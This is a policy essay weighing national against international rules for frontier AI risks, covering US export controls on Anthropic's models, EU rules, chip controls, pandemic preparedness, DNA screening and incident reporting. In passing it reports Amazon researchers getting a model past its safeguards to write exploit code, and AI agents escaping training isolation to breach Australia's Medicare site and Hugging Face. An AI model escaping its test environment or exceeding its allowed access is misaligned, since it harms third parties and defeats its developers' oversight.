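Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company to restrict its models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and given Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations that defend software. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign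 nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

One government had removed a frontier model from the world market in a day, without a treaty. An international body would probably have taken longer. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the US government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

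It is less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

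*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That seems right for Fable 5. Mythos 5 was more capable, but only selected defenders had it, so withdrawing it mostly took a tool away from them.

The main objection to relying on the home state is that everyone else then depends on decisions they have no part in. The June order was aimed at foreigners, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized it as an arbitrary decision, made without formal tests or agreed thresholds, that disrupted customers everywhere. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. A bank in Madrid that wanted to use the model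 to find flaws in its own software would have had to wait for the US government's permission.

Foreign governments can't easily find out what to expect next time either. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, agencies such as Britain's AISI could lose the chance to test American models before release.

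Other countries also suffer if the United States demands too little of its AI companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Panjabi notes that the accord calls for independent assessments and board oversight, but largely leaves companies to decide what safeguards they need and when a risk is serious enough to act. Australians have no vote on whether those terms are enough, even though an American company's agent broke into their Medicare website.

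The legal basis is also weak. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president cannot lawfully create mandatory licensing without a statute that allows it, and the June order does not cite one. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls on Anthropic as an unprecedented use of export control law. A court or a later president could undo protections that people in other countries rely on.

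### Reaching companies abroad

A country with a large market can impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

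These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them by fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or ordering them to withdraw a model from the European market. Other parts of the act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. That delay matters less here because those rules have little to do with computer viruses or pathogens.

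The EU's strict product-liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026, will also make it easier to sue, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, prefers product liability to having officials approve models. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without a regulator having to foresee each danger. But a pandemic would cause far more damage than a company could pay for.

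Setting conditions on market access protects Europeans mostly as users of AI. A company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a version of Llama that could handle images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Someone outside Europe could still use a withheld model to make a pathogen that reaches Europe. European law would make this harder only if the developer sold the same safer model everywhere. That is quite likely for safeguards that a developer trains into a model, since making two versions costs extra, but a company can easily switch a filter on its own servers on or off by country. A developer that publishes its weights and does no business in Europe has little to fear from European fines.

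The United States can influence Chinese AI developers by restricting their supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the companies that design and make them depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of these chips and chipmaking machines to China. Chips are easier to control than models, which can be copied over the internet.

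American policy on chip exports keeps changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration scrapped it that May and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the administration did not make clear what the replacement would contain. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider allowing Nvidia to sell China its H200, an advanced chip that earlier rules had barred.

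Restricted chips also get past the controls. In early 2025 Ball found substantial evidence of smuggling, and the US agency that enforces the controls worried that Chinese firms were renting restricted chips through cloud services. The agency was short of money and used outdated computer systems. That December, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. Attempts to close the gaps greatly expanded the policy. Ball observes that in about two years a restriction on a narrow range of products became a US plan to regulate large data centers in every country.

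Ball thought the chip controls had worked reasonably well until then, but that they had also pushed China to develop its own chips. Once it succeeds, the controls will lose their effect. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The controls may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows how good its models would be without them, but they have not stopped nearly up-to-date models from becoming widely available.

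Some supporters say the export controls are instead meant to keep China from running AI on a large enough scale to benefit its whole economy. Even if that worked, it would do little to prevent misuse, because a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only one good model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the dangers of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

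### Defenses that work against any attacker

Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from an attack or outbreak. A hospital that has patched a software flaw is safe from a worm that exploits it, whether the attacker used an American AI model, a Chinese one or none. Countries can build resilience without controlling foreign developers, which is probably the best argument for national action.

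In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on doubts about its future capabilities. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

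Governments also have better reasons to pay for resilience than for prevention, as Barrett expected for bioterrorism. A country that vaccinates its residents or secures its power stations gets most of the benefit itself, so it needs less persuasion from other countries.

#### Patching

The June 2026 order on frontier models also told American officials to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks which are real, and decides which repairs are most urgent. The cybersecurity agency CISA must issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies and help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools.

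Participation is voluntary for those outside the federal government. England had a similar problem before WannaCry, when NHS Digital could tell hospitals to install a patch but could not make them do it. A government can solve this problem with a domestic law and enough money for the work. When the clearinghouse gets a flaw in widely used software fixed, people in other countries can install the fix too, so a national program like this provides some global protection without an agreement.

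#### Vaccines and clean air

Since AI is better at altering known viruses than at inventing new ones, Kaelber thinks the most important defense is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. He would add a few measures specific to AI. He also warns that an altered virus could evade existing drugs. Stockpiles would then be of limited use, and countries would need to adapt drugs and vaccines quickly.

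The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, lists measures that a country could have ready before an outbreak:

- testing wastewater for signs of a new disease
- developing a library of vaccines in advance
- planning human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly
- setting up a pandemic trust fund
- forming temporary partnerships with industry, like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up COVID-19 vaccines in the United States

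Tabarrok chose these measures because they don't require unusually wise politicians in a crisis. The money is set aside in advance, and agreed warning signs trigger action. He says none of the technologies is very expensive. He also asks what will happen with open-weight models that no large company controls. Better preparation is a partial answer, since it works without help from the models' developers.

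Cleaner indoor air can also reduce infections before anyone has identified the pathogen. Suppose each person with an airborne disease infects two others on average, and 70% of infections come from shared air in buildings where better ventilation and filters would help. If those improvements halved such infections, each person would infect 1.3 others on average. The tenth round of infection from a single case would then infect about 14 people instead of about 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that a measure can be far from perfect and still give a country much more time.

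Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, doubt that defenders can keep up, because physical defenses grow more slowly than AI's ability to help attackers. A better model may take only hours to download, whereas filters have to go into one building after another and vaccines need factories. They still think the problem is very tractable, but say that teams to build the defenses are missing. Tabarrok shares part of the worry, and warns that faster science won't lead to faster protection if institutions are slow to turn discoveries into treatments that reach people.

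Resilience also varies between countries. A rich country might contain an outbreak that overwhelmed a poorer one, and then face new cases from there for years. New Zealand, which protected its people better than most countries did, still relied on vaccines from abroad. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for securing the United States, but it includes a part on expanding resilience worldwide. The title refers to the idea that attackers are less likely to try if they expect little effect. Resilience might discourage a government with limited aims, but perhaps not someone who would be satisfied with a smaller disaster.

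### DNA screening and the suppliers abroad

Governments can also make it harder to turn a design into a pathogen. Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. A person then reviews any suspicious orders. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including a specialized biology model that rules on frontier models might miss.

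American companies began screening voluntarily, and successive administrations have since taken it up. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for a legal requirement, since both parties see screening as a matter of national security and the industry wants clear rules. But Congress has been slow, and Panjabi reports that a bipartisan Senate bill has not moved since January. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own efforts.

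National rules on DNA suppliers leave a gap because DNA can be mailed across borders. Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA from a supplier in Germany. No Canadian rule on suppliers would have applied to that order. Even if every American company screened carefully, a determined buyer could look for a company elsewhere that didn't, or split an order among several so that none of them saw the whole sequence. These workarounds could cancel much of the benefit of national screening.

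Hopkins suggests using the American market to narrow the gap. If foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many might start screening without a treaty. The United States would have to require screening of all a supplier's orders, because a rule that covered only American customers would let the supplier sell to everyone else without screening. Even then, the rule wouldn't affect companies with no American customers. Hopkins also recommends that the government buy only from suppliers that screen, and that the United States align its rules with international technical standards.

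Some scientists don't need to order finished DNA from a supplier because they can make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer. Panjabi wants screening to cover both these machines and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers remotely. A manufacturer could build screening into a synthesizer before selling it, so a rule in the country of manufacture could protect people wherever the machine went. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments to build several layers of defense before AI's usefulness for biological weapons becomes undeniable. Layers would help because a buyer who got around the screening would still have to make the virus, and a country with good surveillance might detect the outbreak early.

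### What could go wrong with a global rule

One argument for national control is that it works well enough. Another is that global control could itself be dangerous.

Whoever controls the release of frontier models would have great power. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors limited government, published a warning that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Ball adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could all lobby a single AI regulator to hold back tools that threaten their incomes. Both were writing about American regulation, but a bad global regulator would be harder to escape because nobody could move to a country outside its reach.

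American experience suggests that national control carries the same danger. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that under an unpublished framework an administration could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a model when the president's family had invested in its competitor. It does not claim that either has happened. It proposes a law that would require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court. Democracies already have legislatures that can pass such a law and courts that can hear the challenges, which gives them an advantage over most treaty bodies. However, no single president would control a global regulator.

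Repressive governments would have a say in a global rule too, and they might use it against their critics, as human rights groups fear they will use the UN cybercrime convention. Ball thinks each country has the right to decide how to use AI unless the harm would be catastrophic, and he doubts anyone could enforce even that limit without monitoring all uses of AI everywhere.

This is a serious objection to a global rule on how people use AI, but a much weaker one to a global rule on developing and releasing frontier models. The reason appears in Ball's own case for domestic regulation. If only a few firms build such models, inspectors can supervise those firms without watching the public. Open-weight models bring back part of the problem, but a rule that applied before their release would still not require monitoring users.

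The third danger is that a global regulator could make the same mistake everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists this among the drawbacks of coordination. Whether many national regulators would be safer depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose ten countries regulate separately, and each has a 20% chance of getting a rule wrong.

| Type of mistake | One shared regulator | Ten separate regulators |
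|---|---|---|
| Too strict, so that people lose useful tools | 20% chance that everyone loses them | About a 0.00001% chance that everyone does |
| Too lax, so that one country's mistake endangers all | 20% chance | 89% chance |

Variety in national rules protects people from overly strict ones, because some countries will probably get the rule right and others can learn from them. But variety makes a failure more likely when the danger crosses borders and one lax country is enough to cause it. The figures assume that countries make mistakes independently, whereas real regulators often copy one another, and that any of the ten countries could be the source of the harm. The table still suggests that a shared rule makes more sense for AI help with pathogens than for AI in hiring or medicine, where a country's mistakes mostly hurt its own people.

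Ball proposes that, even within one country, the government license several private regulators rather than rely on a single one. AI developers could choose among them, and those that met their regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing their models. To stop developers from flocking to the most lenient regulator, the government could cancel that regulator's license, and every company it had certified would lose its legal protection.

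The plan might keep rules up to date better than a slow government agency would, but it would do little for people abroad. A foreign victim of misuse could lose the chance to sue an American developer, without having had any say in the standards that replaced the lawsuit. The plan also would not reach Chinese developers that chose to ignore it.

Ball does not oppose international talks and accepts that AI may one day need a global system, but in April 2025 he saw no path to one while the United States and China were in a wide-ranging struggle. He wanted the United States to develop rules at home that other countries could adopt later. This would help even people who want a treaty, because negotiators would know which rules had worked. The risk is that domestic rules may not be good enough until a global system exists.

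### Which risks does national action leave?

How far a country can protect itself depends on the risk and on whether it is home to frontier developers.

| Risk | A country with frontier developers | A country without them | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks through flaws that have patches | Can require important organizations to install them | Can do the same | Losses through suppliers and customers abroad |
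| Harm from a company's closed models and agents | Can supervise its own companies during training | Can set conditions for selling there, and penalize companies that do business there | Foreign victims depend on the developer's home state |
| An epidemic of a familiar virus | Can prepare vaccines, surveillance and cleaner air | Can do the same if it has the money, but may have to import vaccines | New cases from countries that cannot afford to prepare |
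| Misuse of open-weight models | Can stop its own developers from publishing them | Can do little except defend itself | Models from any country that still allows publication |
| A new pathogen that spreads before a vaccine exists | Can slow it and try to keep it out | Can do the same, usually with fewer resources | Possibly very large losses everywhere |

Countries can best protect themselves against attacks on software flaws that already have patches and outbreaks of familiar viruses, because remedies exist and the country that pays for them benefits. Much of the harm from WannaCry came through a flaw that had already been patched. Such attacks and outbreaks also happen often enough for governments to learn from their failures. A severe pandemic started with the help of an open-weight model is the hardest case for national control. The country that suffered most might have had no influence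 over the model's developer, its user or the DNA supplier, and it would find out whether its defenses were good enough only after the pathogen arrived.

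## What kind of international rules would the argument justify?

The argument from computer viruses and pandemics makes a good case for worldwide reporting of serious AI incidents, and for common safety standards in the few countries whose companies develop frontier models. It is a weaker case for a treaty requiring every state to admit inspectors, since most states have no developers to inspect.

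Supporters of global rules have made proposals ranging from an annual conference to checks on the chips in data centers. The table starts with the least demanding proposal.

| Rule | States that have to take part | How others could notice cheating | Version of the argument that supports it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science and talks | Any that want to | States promise nothing, so they can't cheat | All three, weakly |
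| Incident reporting | Those with frontier developers, and ideally all | Victims or employees may reveal an incident | Misuse and self-spreading |
| Duty to prevent harm abroad | It already binds all states | The injured state has to prove carelessness | Misuse |
| Minimum standards with trade barriers | Developers' home states and the largest markets | Auditors check national regulators | Misuse |
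| Inspecting agency | All with frontier developers | Inspectors visit companies | Misuse and precedent |
| Limit on computing power | All with many advanced chips | Inspectors check the chips | Self-spreading |

### Shared science and talks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and don't represent their countries. They summarize existing research without recommending policies. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favor.

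The first Dialogue drew more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states to Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The next will be in New York in May 2027. Delegations did not agree even on basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, but neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. The statements also offered little on which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

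Most delegations wanted access to AI. This fits Bengio's proposed bargain of benefits in return for monitoring, but the Dialogue has so far produced much more interest in the benefits than in the monitoring.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, complain that the scientists and the diplomats have no organized way to talk to each other. They want the panel's evidence to reach negotiators before the May meeting, and they want a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend. They also think companies should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require this.

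The UN's climate panel is a partly encouraging precedent. It published its first report in 1990, and states adopted a climate treaty two years later, but global emissions kept rising. Scientific agreement can help start negotiations and still not lead states to take expensive measures. An AI panel also has to rely on companies for much of its evidence, and AI models may change a good deal between its reports.

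### Reporting incidents as countries report outbreaks

*Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026), a Project Syndicate essay from April, borrows more directly from disease control. Woods, a political economist at Oxford, wants the G20 to set up expert groups on cyberattacks and biological threats. Their members would get to know one another before a crisis, as the G7's finance officials have long done. They would then write basic rules under which governments, companies and researchers could report AI-related dangers, perhaps through an existing international organization.

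Woods's shared warning system would not need a treaty, and she would go ahead with it even if the United States or China refused to take part. She would combine it with national laws requiring independent safety audits, disclosure of problems after release, and filters that block help with biological weapons.

With a warning, other countries know to look for the same attack on their own computers. A warning might also help stop people who try one AI company after another, as the developers of the chikungunya platform did, but only if the other companies were willing to turn them away.

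The Medicare breach gives some idea of what a reporting rule could achieve. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell the Australian government. If a rule had required a report within three days of discovery, Australia would have found out roughly 26 days sooner. To shorten the first delay, the United States would have had to make OpenAI watch its agents more closely, which it could have done without an international rule.

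Companies would need to know which incidents to report. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report an outbreak if it answers yes to two of four questions. A similar test for AI could ask:

1. Was the harm serious?
2. Was the AI's behavior unusual or unexpected?
3. Did the incident affect another country, or could it have done?
4. Could the same thing happen with models that other people are using?

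The Medicare breach did little direct damage, but it would pass this test because it was unusual and happened in another country. OpenAI's discovery in May 2026 that agents in training had found a way to reach the internet would also pass. A report at that stage would have been the most useful, because the attack on Hugging Face was still more than a month away.

The health regulations aim to let countries share information, in Woods's words, "without fear of ostracism or reprisal", but South Africa's report on Omicron still led to travel bans. An AI company that reports an incident may also lose customers or face lawsuits. American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. AI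 companies might report more if governments gave them similar protection, although victims would still need a way to claim compensation.

A company or government may keep an incident quiet until outsiders detect it. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation two days later. That September, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify any country that a nuclear accident could affect. Victims of AI agents may also notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. But if an agent breaks out of a test and is caught before it reaches anyone else, only the company's employees may know, so a reporting rule would need to protect employees who speak up.

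Compulsory reporting has some support on the American right. An opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, calls for it so that the public doesn't have to rely on Silicon Valley's goodwill. A domestic law could make American companies report to the US government, but an international rule would be needed to make the government pass their warnings on to other countries.

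### The channel between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington that ended on September 25, 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the channel one for "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", while Beijing used "AI incidents".

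The Americans had proposed the idea a few days earlier for incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. He quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought it might set a precedent for other countries. Yang reports that, for now, the arrangement just lets US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng contact each other directly. It has no permanent technical staff.

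EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after a warning. It also cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

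Suppose an agent in an American company's test broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see computers in the United States attacking their power supply, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. Two countries can agree between themselves to give each other such explanations, so a small-group agreement is enough.

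But the channel would have done nothing for Australia. Yang thinks people are wrong to judge the summit by the model of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A hotline suits a crisis between two governments that control the weapons, whereas AI incidents can begin in a company or with a single user, and the victims may be anywhere. He would have preferred a real early-warning system to what he considers a symbolic hotline.

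The two countries could also share methods for testing models. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. MacCarthy suggests in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that American and Chinese experts could compare ways to check whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Detailed tests could themselves reveal dangerous information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, would start with non-sensitive technical information.

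### The duty not to harm other countries

One rule against cross-border harm already binds states, even if they have signed no treaty. It is part of customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to an arbitration tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory in ways that cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions.

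The International Court of Justice applied a broader version in 1949, after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges wrote that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

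Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's top lawyer, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that recent warnings from the heads of AI companies demand international efforts to regulate the technology. They want their profession to work urgently on AI. Lawyers can start with the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

The duty requires reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs. For AI, reasonable care might require the United States to make its developers assess risks, isolate agents in training and warn foreign victims promptly. The firmer obligations on American companies that Bengio requested would be one way to meet the duty.

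This rule fits the misuse argument's concern with harm to foreigners better than a new treaty might, because a state can't escape it by staying out. But it is hard to enforce:

- Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. A government could say that voluntary commitments are enough.
- The injured state has to prove what caused the harm. If someone in a third country used an open-weight model to make a pathogen, it would have to show that the developer's government should have prevented this.
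- The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.
- Some governments doubt that the duty covers computer networks in the same way. Britain said in 2021 that state practice was not yet sufficient to establish a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

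Canada had agreed to arbitration over the smelter, and the United States could have retaliated with pollution of its own. Australia has no similar leverage over the United States. The duty may be more useful as a basis for negotiation, since a treaty or agreed standard could spell out what a careful government has to do.

### Minimum standards backed by trade barriers

Robert Trager and colleagues set out one such plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. International auditors would check the national regulators, who would still license and inspect companies and could go further than the minimum.

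Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of an uncertified country's AI. They could also stop selling that country advanced chips and other materials for developing AI. A country that tolerated careless developers would then lose trade, making regulatory arbitrage less profitable. This is close to the commercial barriers Bengio told the Senate about.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. After it found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand rechecked its airlines and strengthened its regulator, and the agency withdrew its warning in 2017. The flight restrictions gave Thailand a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, and no inspector had to visit every plane.

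The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak rules. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw the financing of terrorism. Banks helped by treating those countries as riskier. Her findings are better evidence that pressure changes laws than that it prevents attacks, because passing a law is easier to measure than stopping the money.

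AI would be harder to police at the border than airlines. An inspector can see which airline owns a plane, but can't tell from a shipment of shirts which AI model designed the advertising or planned the deliveries. If the ban covered every product made, sold or delivered with AI's help, it could soon cover almost everything. A narrower ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, but people could still download open-weight models without buying anything.

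The plan does not need every country to join at first. If the United States, the EU and China all took part, few developers could afford to lose those markets. The plan would therefore work well against careless companies, which matters for preventing misuse because people who would misuse AI depend on those companies' models for help. It would do much less about a person in an uncertified country who already has a model and exports nothing.

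A rule that developers must secure their models against theft and stop them from helping with pathogens would address the danger that supporters cite. The argument from viruses and pandemics would not justify further rules on content, or certification that members use to protect their own companies.

### International inspectors

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Elders, a group that includes Mary Robinson, say they called for an international AI safety body the same month and that Robinson repeated the call after a summit in Seoul in 2024.

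An AI agency could test models before release, check how well companies protected the weights, and read their records of agents' behavior. Every state with a frontier developer would need to join. Joining would be a small burden for the others, since most would have nothing to inspect. Many IAEA members similarly have little or no nuclear material.

The IAEA's history shows how states can cheat. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq concentrated on material the government had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site they visited regularly. States later approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but each country decides whether to accept it. An AI agency could face a similar problem if a company showed inspectors one model and developed a more capable one elsewhere.

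Ahmet Üzümcü has direct experience of a stricter system, having run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. In 2023 its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 metric tons. That is a considerable success, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors to do the same. Syria, however, continued to carry out chemical attacks after joining in 2013 and declaring a stockpile. Inspectors could establish what had happened, but Russia's veto at the Security Council protected Syria from punishment.

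Inspectors could catch a careless AI company more easily than a government determined to hide a military project. That may be enough for the misuse argument, which mainly concerns models the public can use, because a company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people.

### Limits on computing power

The most demanding proposals would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic. A 2025 paper by its researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Governments would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The EU presumes that its strictest duties apply above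 10²⁵ operations.

Inspectors could look for large data centers because training takes a lot of chips. An H100 chip can plausibly do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Limit on training | Chips that could reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 96,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9,600 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 960 |
| 10²³ operations | 96 |

A lower limit needs much more intrusive inspection, because a room with 96 chips is easy to miss, while a building with 96,000 uses as much electricity as a town.

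The limit would also have to fall over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1/64 as many in four years, and about 150 of the same chips could do it in a month. A rule that at first covered only a few giant data centers could eventually cover ordinary companies and universities.

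Yonadav Shavit described a way to check compliance in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether their fingerprints matched the record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model's weights, so a company could prove some facts about its training without giving away its secrets.

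Random checks can work well on chips that inspectors know about. Suppose a country has a million such chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Random checks don't help with chips the inspectors don't know about, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past American export controls, so inspectors would also need records from the factories.

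The self-spreading version of the argument supports a limit best. If a future model could spread by itself, it might be too late for rules once someone had trained it. That would be a weakest-link problem, which is a strong reason for global control. The misuse version offers less support, because people could still misuse every model published before the limit took effect.

### Would governments agree?

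Robinson and Üzümcü argue that because the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, it must now do the same for AI. According to The Elders, Robinson had already signed an open letter in 2024 stating that no country can tackle the biggest risks alone. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, adds that rivals have contained nuclear and cyber threats before.

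Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, although American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to build a bomb. Countries were able to agree on the treaty partly because most of them only had to give up something they didn't have, while the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them.

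AI treaties that limit the leading countries would require more. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, says the parties must be few, see the same danger and agree that they need to deal with it. He thinks the first arms control treaties with Moscow were possible because leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. In his view, China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

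Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The same could happen with limits on computing power, since a country with fewer chips would give up less. He thinks a deal on AI and biological weapons could be either a promise by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders not to do such research or an agreement on technical thresholds. He considers such a promise unlikely for now and an agreement on thresholds premature.

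His objections are much weaker against incident reporting, which doesn't require a lasting definition of a dangerous model. A country can also benefit from warnings even if others sometimes fail to report incidents. The United States and China have since agreed to set up their channel.

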